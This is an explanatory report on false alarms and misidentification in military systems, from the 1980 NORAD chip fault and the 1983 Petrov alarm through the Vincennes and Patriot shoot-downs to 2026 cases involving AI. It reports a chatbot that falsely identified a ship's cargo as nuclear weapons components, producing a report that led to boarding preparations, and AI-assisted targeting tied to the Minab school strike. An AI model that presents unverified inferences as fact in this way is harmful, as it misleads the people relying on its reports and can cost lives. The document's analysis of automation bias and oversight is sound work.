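At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions at the time were to alert them on any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

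Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the command posts concluded that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers from one another. Air Force officers told the senators that all the posts had reached this conclusion "within minutes", but gave no more exact time.

The fault was in the communications. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty integrated circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. When engineers ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false warnings reappeared and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*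 (1980) records that this second alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence in Brown's later report saying that the suspected circuit, which cost 46 cents, would not fail again in tests.

The checking procedure caused some of the activity on 3 June. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no attack. Such a conference automatically set off protective measures, and the flying command post for the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. According to the National Security Archive, the plane stayed in the air for several hours.

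NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also added a program to check outgoing messages against the incoming data, and a display that let its staff see for the first time what it was sending to the other posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These repairs addressed known faults, and GAO accepted that no system could cover every exception. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had continued.

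Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, is less reassured. He thinks officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. Hart and Goldwater did worry that a real attack could be missed. They doubted that the command posts could have dealt with one that came after a spell of stray data, when everyone was busy looking for the fault.

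### September 1983: sunlight on the clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the first alert its highest reliability rating.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer their best guess at what caused the alarm. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen to keep reflected sunlight out of its sensors. That night the sun, the missile fields and the satellite were aligned so that high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the sensors, where it would have looked like missile exhaust.

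Petrov had two main reasons for doubt. He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, drawing on a 2013 interview with him, recounts that other operators watching the missile fields by separate means told him they had registered no launches. The rules still required him to rely on the computer. The strength of the alert also bothered him, because the target had passed 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. If those checks used data from the same satellite, passing them all added very little evidence of an attack.

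Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He did not say how long he had taken, but the siren went off again a minute after the first alert, and Forden estimates that the whole incident probably lasted less than ten minutes. But Petrov did not feel sure until 23 minutes had passed and no missile had landed. He said later that he had thought the odds were 50-50. According to Physics Today, the ground radars, which would have picked up missiles some minutes after launch, showed nothing unusual.

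Petrov's argument from the number of missiles happened to be right, but it relied on an assumption about American plans. A small first strike or an unauthorised launch would also have looked like five missiles. Forden also points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, Petrov would have lost his main reason for doubt, and the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake.

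*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that the nuclear-weapons researcher Pavel Podvig disputes the popular view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig says that alerts went up the chain of command automatically, that false alarms were fairly common, and that Soviet leaders would have ordered a launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could have launched a missile. Podvig's account is more convincing than the popular one because it rests on how the Soviet system worked, although nobody knows what the leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the alert. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage in contradicting a system the Soviet military was proud of.

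The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. This satellite, added after the alarm, was an independent second sensor in the sense used in the table above.

### What a trained classifier changes

The systems of 1979 to 1983 compared signals with thresholds and stored signatures that people had chosen. A trained classifier learns from examples which features separate an attack from a harmless event. Engineers have recordings of single launches to train it on, because states test long-range missiles in peacetime and, as Forden notes, American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War. For a mass attack, engineers would have to use simulations. The alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, and a classifier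 trained on similar simulations might well have scored it as a near-perfect match.

The shortage of real attacks also makes it hard to test how well the classifier detects them. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of attacks, engineers would need about 300 real attacks in a row without a miss. At one attack every ten years, that would take 3,000 years. They can measure the false-alarm rate much more easily, since the hypothetical system meets 1,000 harmless events every day. A manufacturer can therefore offer good evidence that its classifier rarely raises false alarms in ordinary conditions, but far weaker evidence that it would detect a real attack.

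Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each answer. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and 99 out of every 100 events that score 0.99 are attacks. In use, harmless events outnumber attacks by 3.65 million to one, so an event with the same score has only about a one in 37,000 chance of being an attack. Engineers can correct the score if they know the true base rate, but they do not know it for nuclear attack. They also cannot check the scores against experience, as weather forecasters do when they count how often it rained on the days they gave a 90% chance of rain. The Soviet computer's "highest" reliability rating in 1983 had the same defect. It described how well the signal matched a missile launch, but operators could easily take it for the probability of an attack.

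The scores may also be wrong when conditions differ from the training data, a problem called distribution shift, or when an adversary tries to fool the sensors.

A satellite and a radar may fail for different reasons, but if one AI model interprets both, a flaw in that model can cause it to misread both at once. The operator then sees two sensors agree and believes the alarm is 96% likely to be real, when the true figure may be closer to the 5% in the table. In 1979 and 1980, officers avoided this mistake because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. In June 1980, disagreement between the displays was one of the clues that the alarm was false. A model that combined all the incoming data into one score and sent it to every command post could have hidden that disagreement.

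### Where AI could reduce false alarms

The case for using AI here is serious. A model that combines many sensors can detect a launch that each sensor registers only faintly, and can dismiss a strong signal from one sensor if the others should have detected it but did not. It can do this in seconds, leaving people more of the few minutes they have.

Harmless events also provide plenty of training data. The 3,703 routine conferences of 1979 and early 1980 all arose from a physical phenomenon detected by the sensors or from a change to the sensors. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the Russians had gained an "enviable database" of natural phenomena and had modified their system to filter out events like that of 1983. In the invented example, a filter that removed 90% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 2.6% to 21%. An independent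 sensor would raise it much more than a filter would, but the two can be combined.

Such a filter works best against causes that engineers already know. The test data of 1979, the chip of 1980 and the sunlight of 1983 were all new when they caused false alarms. Forden observes that the Americans made repairs after the first alarm, and a different kind of failure followed seven months later. But a program that compared the warning display with the raw sensor data would have exposed both American errors, whatever their cause. It would not have needed to be a trained model, since the check that NORAD added in 1980 was an ordinary program.

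The United States is modernising the sensors, computers and communications it would use to detect a nuclear attack and order a response. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, treats AI as part of that effort. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The Federation thinks better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if the armed forces manage hazards such as automation bias, hallucinations and exploitable software. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in a Washington speech reported by Warrior Maven that AI could help to process overwhelming amounts of data, but that people would still make decisions about nuclear weapons.

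The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches has overshadowed a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide. A president who decides personally but relies on a score that nobody has been able to check is in a worse position than the officers of 1979, who could look at the radar data.

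More countries may soon depend on such warnings. In written testimony to the US Congress, Gebara (2026) described China as shifting towards a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture. A country new to this posture would have a shorter record of harmless events to train a filter on, much as the Soviet Union did in 1983. It would also have less reason to wait for a second sensor.

An armed force that wants the benefits of the classifier can run it beside the older system for a year or more, without letting the classifier raise alarms. Engineers should count the harmless events for which both systems would have raised an alarm. If there are many more of these than chance would produce, the classifier is not an independent check, however accurate it is by itself. Command posts should also keep a direct line to each sensor, and their officers should practise using it.

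## Identifying a target and checking the machine's answer

After a sensor detects something, somebody must decide what it is and whose it is. That decision can be wrong even when the object is real. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter, and in 2026 American missiles hit a school that military records listed as part of an Iranian base.

### How forces tell friends, enemies and civilians apart

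Military aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that automatically answers coded questions, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Airliners' transponders reply with a number that air traffic controllers assign to the flight. Operators also look at how an aircraft moves, listen for radar signals that suggest its type, and challenge the pilot by radio.

Analysts identify buildings from images and intercepted communications, each of which has its own weaknesses. They store the result in a target database, and planners may use that record years later.

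| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A correct coded reply marks a friend | A friend's equipment may fail, or the operator may read another aircraft's reply |
| Movement | A steady climb along an air corridor suits an airliner | An attacker can fly the same path |
| Radio challenge | An answer may settle the matter | The pilot may not hear the call or realise whom it concerns |
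| Imagery | Shape, size and activity | The image may be old, or taken in bad weather or from an unfamiliar angle |
| Target database | What analysts believed when they last reviewed the site | The site's use may have changed since then |
| Human confirmation | A second reading of the evidence | The second person may simply repeat the first person's conclusion |

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

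On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. Intelligence officers had warned of a possible attack over the American holiday weekend. The ship lay almost beneath the centre of the airliner's corridor. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, later reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes.

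The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". Local guidance put every track from Iran in much the same category, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later ordered a correction. An operator then picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Flight 655 never sent that code. The operator had aimed his equipment at the area around the airport, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only once, and the ship's main radar system held only the airliner's civilian code. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

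Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on to Rogers without checking the console in front of him. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board.

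Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. The petty officer was sure he was watching an attack, and his mind may have rejected data that did not fit, much as Jervis's theory would predict. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently.

*The Vicennes incident*, a paper by researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines another possibility. The computers gave each aircraft a track number, and someone may have confused Flight 655's number with that of another aircraft in the area. A sailor who looked up the wrong number would have read the correct altitude of a different aircraft, and the numbering system would be partly to blame for the mistake.

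The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and had not answered. Both officers were reviewing the conduct of their own forces, and both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably, so their judgement on blame deserves some caution. Their finding that the aircraft was climbing is much more reliable, because the data tapes agree with information from a second American ship, the USS Sides.

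### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the track had met all the classification criteria and the crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

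A Patriot battery also shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shoot-downs and a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy one. The Patriot system had classified one of the downed aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News dates the three incidents to March and April 2003.

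Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. The jet's IFF had failed. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, also lists the wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, explains that these criteria covered missiles from around the world, so they were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

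The crew had little time to question the result. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes, but that is the time from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board found, more broadly, that the way Patriot was operated did not suit the war. Its operation was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a rare classification error could kill friendly crews. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had already performed poorly in exercises, and some batteries had weak links to other radars and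 to their own headquarters.

The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine missiles intercepted. A crew that stops to question every track may lose the seconds it needs to stop a real missile.

On the Vincennes, people overrode correct data, while the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification. Telling crews to trust their machines more would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second. Separating measurements from classifications is more useful. Altitude is a measurement, but "F-14" and "anti-radiation missile" are conclusions that depend on assumptions. A person checking a classification should look for a measurement that does not fit it, such as increasing altitude for a supposed attacker. Neither case was purely a human or a machine failure. The Vincennes's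 large screens did not show altitude, and the Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes in the Patriot incidents.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Engineers wrote the Patriot's criteria by hand, whereas a trained classifier learns its own from examples. Those learned criteria can fail in the field when conditions differ from the training data, a problem called distribution shift. A classifier trained on photographs of tanks in a summer desert may learn to identify tanks by dark shapes and hard shadows on pale sand. In snow or under camouflage nets those clues disappear, but the classifier still assigns a category and may give it a high confidence score.

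Even a small change in the images can make a classifier less accurate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new photographs, which they had collected by closely following the method behind a well-known public test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the categories were the same and nobody had tried to fool the programs.

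Military examples are fewer and less well documented. In 2021, Tucker reported in Defense One that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force had described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at a slant. On images of several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it appeared to be about 90% accurate but was right perhaps 25% of the time. Simpson blamed the training data. He gave no sample size, so the 25% is only an illustration.

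The best-known field figures concern Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by applying AI to drone video. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in one American corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow. Judging the algorithms' accuracy also requires knowing the share of trucks or tractors they wrongly call tanks.

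Image recognition has improved since these results, but the US military has not published comparable field results for the versions it used in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much better those versions are or how they perform in smoke, snow or a new region. Buyers should ask for separate figures for each condition, because an overall score can hide poor performance in one of them. A hypothetical program that is 95% accurate in clear weather and 30% accurate in snow would score 88.5% on a test in which one image in ten showed snow and the rest showed clear weather.

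AI can also make identification safer. A program can compare each target's record with the newest image of the site, or warn a crew when a spoken report contradicts the radar. On the USS Vincennes, where crew members reported that a climbing airliner was descending, even a simple "climbing" label might have been enough to correct the error.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By March, an early American assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026; The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation as saying that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck the school and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible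 (summarised in Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. The American target database still listed it as a military site.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.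 The military has an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three of CNN's sources, who describe a different failure. They say that the software used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts can both be true, but they call for different fixes. Connecting the databases would help if the analyst's note never reached the planners, but if planners saw warnings and went ahead anyway, it would mainly add another warning that they could ignore.

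AI's role is disputed, and reports differ on how close it came to choosing targets. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, which combines imagery and other intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used with it. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

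According to officials cited by Bloomberg, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

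On the available evidence, AI did not create the original error, which had been in the database for years. AI may have helped the error go unnoticed by speeding up the work and giving staff the impression that software was checking the records. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order to open with an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. To establish what Maven contributed, investigators would have to publish what it displayed about the school and who saw it.

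The Pentagon has not released the findings of the independent investigation into the Iran school strike. Central Command received them in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final public account. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release.

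The number of dead is also uncertain. Bloomberg counts more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April. That count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. In March, Michigan Public reported at least 165 dead and The Intercept at least 175. The prosecutor's figure has the clearest breakdown, but it comes from an official of a government at war. A UN-backed fact-finding mission also put the toll above 150, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

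### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine raised no warning. The officials' account of Minab describes the second error.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

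A short introductory course could therefore produce overconfident users, but the experiment does not prove this. The researchers could randomly assign the advice but not people's existing knowledge of AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways too.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with about 560 people in total, the first with students in a laboratory and the second with adults online. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its answer, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

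The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their identification in nearly three-fifths of cases in the laboratory and about two-thirds online, and their accuracy fell substantially. They also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

The images passed so quickly that many participants must have been unsure of their first answer. It is reasonable to defer to an adviser who is probably better informed, and participants had little chance to discover that the machine's answers were guesses. The result therefore applies best to reviewers who have weak evidence and no record of the machine's past errors. An experienced crew might know more about how its system fails.

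But training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. One event was a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Pilots who received it shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Because these were professionals doing a familiar task, the study is closer to a military control room than an online survey is, though it is small and old.

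*Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer all affected how much people relied on it. Explanations did not always help, because very technical or very simple ones could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Most of this work comes from civilian fields such as medicine.

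Military crews differ from the people in these studies in ways that could make them more or less likely to catch a machine's error. They practise together, know their equipment and bear real responsibility for mistakes. But they also work when tired and frightened, defer to rank, and may have learned to trust the system, as the Patriot operators had. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists, but a commander could not use their figures to predict how often a particular unit would catch the machine's errors.

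### What happens when the number of targets grows

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 100 targets during a ten-hour shift, and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, which leaves 2. Faster software then proposes 500 targets in the same time with the same error rate, so 50 are wrong. The hurried reviewer catches only 40% of them, which leaves 30.

| | 100 targets | 500 targets |
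|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed | 10 | 50 |
| Time for each target | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Wrong targets caught | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 30 |
| Share of all proposals approved | 92% | 96% |

The software is as accurate as before, but 15 times as many errors get through. If the reviewer still caught 80% of the wrong targets, 10 errors would get through, so the hurried review accounts for the other 20. To keep the total at 2, the reviewer would have to catch 96% of the wrong targets in a fifth of the time.

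If the reviewer rejects no correct targets, the approval rate barely changes. A supervisor cannot judge the quality of a review from how often people say yes, because even a careful reviewer approves most proposals when most of them are right. The supervisor needs to know how many of the wrong proposals the reviewer catches.

### Signs that review has become a formality

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story from a group that campaigns on civilian harm, shows how this might happen. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence that a man is a fighter. She cannot check the machine translations, skips the remaining evidence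 and confirms the software's score. The story is not evidence of how often this occurs, but a unit can look for similar signs in its own work:

- The time for each target is too short to open the images and read the record. A supervisor can work this out from the length of the shift and the number of approvals.
- The reviewer sees a label and a score, but not the original measurements, the date of the image or the date on which somebody last checked the site's use.
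- Nobody knows the catch rate. Supervisors can measure it in exercises by planting known errors among the proposals, including civilian sites with old military records.
- A second reviewer sees the first one's answer before looking at the evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.
- Rejecting a target requires a written explanation, while approving one takes a single click.
- Staff can dismiss a warning about old intelligence without recording who dismissed it and why.
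- Optional checks disappear when the workload rises, which is when a reviewer is most likely to miss something.
- Nobody can name the person responsible for finding an outdated record. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected the software to do it, while the company that supplied the software says this was not its responsibility.

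## Writing the intelligence report with a chatbot

Once someone has detected and identified a possible threat, an analyst usually describes it in writing for people who will never see the original evidence. In the spring of 2026, an American analyst used a chatbot for this work. The resulting report was false, and it led US forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship.

### How raw material becomes a report

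An intelligence report may draw on intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' accounts or public documents such as shipping records. An analyst decides which items are relevant, judges how much to trust them, draws a conclusion and writes it up. Other staff may review the draft before the agency distributes it.

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the rules date from 2007 and were revised in 2015 and 2023.

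Under ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should identify the sources behind their judgements and describe anything that affects the quality of those sources, such as their age or the possibility of deception. According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a companion directive on citations requires a numbered endnote whenever an analyst cites a source directly or bases a judgement on one.

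Analysts should also separate information from inference. "The manifest lists 40 steel tubes" is information, while "the tubes are for a nuclear programme" is an inference. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should then assess other plausible explanations, such as ordinary trade for a suspicious cargo, especially when an unlikely event could have serious results.

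The directive gives each expression of likelihood a numerical range:

| Expression | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

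Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. To avoid confusing the two, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The head of each agency must ensure that its reports meet these standards and run a programme to evaluate them. But the directive does not require a second person to open the original evidence before a report goes out. It requires analysts to deliver their work in time for someone to act on it, which can conflict with careful checking. The 2015 text does not mention AI, but its standards apply to the finished report, so an analyst who drafts with a chatbot still has to meet them.

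### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It took place in the spring, during the war with Iran. The analyst worked for a special operations command and was examining intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii.

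Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts CNN's report that the analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says military decision-makers are used to treating this format as reliable. But a chatbot can follow the format correctly whether or not anyone has checked the content.

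The military began planning to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's article and indicates how many of CNN's four anonymous sources supported each claim.

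| Question | What CNN's sources described | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | A chatbot, which the analyst used to interpret the intelligence | Whether it was a commercial product or a government system |
| The cargo | It was not what the report claimed | What it was and where the ship was taking it |
| How close the operation came | Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said military planes were in the air | Whether anyone had given the final order, and how much time was left |
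| How officials found the error | They looked into the report shortly before the operation | What made them look, and what checks anyone had made earlier |

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That claim depends on how the ship's crew and the Chinese government would have reacted to a boarding, which nobody can test. The evidence that American forces had made advanced preparations is stronger because several people described them, but it still comes from a single news report, with no published documents to support it.

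Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. The news agency AFP got no immediate answer from Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, according to its report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official confirmation, denial or correction appears to have followed by early October. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported the reaction of Chinese analysts. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned of the risks of putting speed before verification.

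The Indian Express gives a slightly different account of the error, in which the analyst supplied both the signals intelligence and the public information, and more experienced analysts later caught the mistake. If that is right, the chatbot misread material the analyst already had and could have checked. If the chatbot instead searched government databases by itself, it may have connected the manifest to an unrelated record that the analyst never saw.

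In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. This seems likely, although nobody has published what the analyst did to check the answer. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer. In her experience, bad officers failed to question their data long before AI, but AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

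### How a false statement gets into the draft

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on its training and any documents the user has supplied. The result is often true, but this procedure does not check the finished sentence against the facts. When the model lacks a fact, it can still produce a fluent sentence. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

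Giving the model the right documents helps, because it can draw on their text, but it can still make mistakes. Suppose a manifest lists 200 ring magnets, and an intercepted message about another shipment names a company that once sold parts for uranium centrifuges. The model might invent a sale that connects the two. It might attach the company to the wrong shipment, although both documents are genuine. Or it might correctly report that centrifuges use ring magnets but leave out that loudspeakers use them too. Someone who checked only that the cited documents exist, without reading the passages, could miss all three errors. The public accounts of the Chinese ship case do not explain how the chatbot went wrong, so any of these errors could resemble what happened there.

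The wording of the analyst's question can also contribute to the error. "Does this manifest show nuclear components?" suggests an answer. A more neutral question would be "What is each of these items normally used for?" Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a February 2026 Princeton paper, which found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". It also cites Wharton researchers, who found in January that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. These studies measured how people use chatbots, not how often a chatbot would misread a manifest.

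### How doubts disappear from a summary

Shortening a report means leaving something out, and it is tempting to cut the source notes, the contrary evidence and words such as "possibly". Human editors omit details too, as the NSA did when it merged two intercepts in 1964 and left out their times. A chatbot makes it easy to summarise a summary, and each new version may omit more of the doubts in the original report.

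In a hypothetical example, an analyst suspects that a freighter is carrying centrifuge parts. The case rests on four inferences, and the analyst considers each one 80% likely:

1. A smudged word on the manifest means "rotor tubes".
2. The tubes are for uranium centrifuges and not for ordinary industrial machines.
3. The buyer is acting for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The container is on this freighter and not on a later one.

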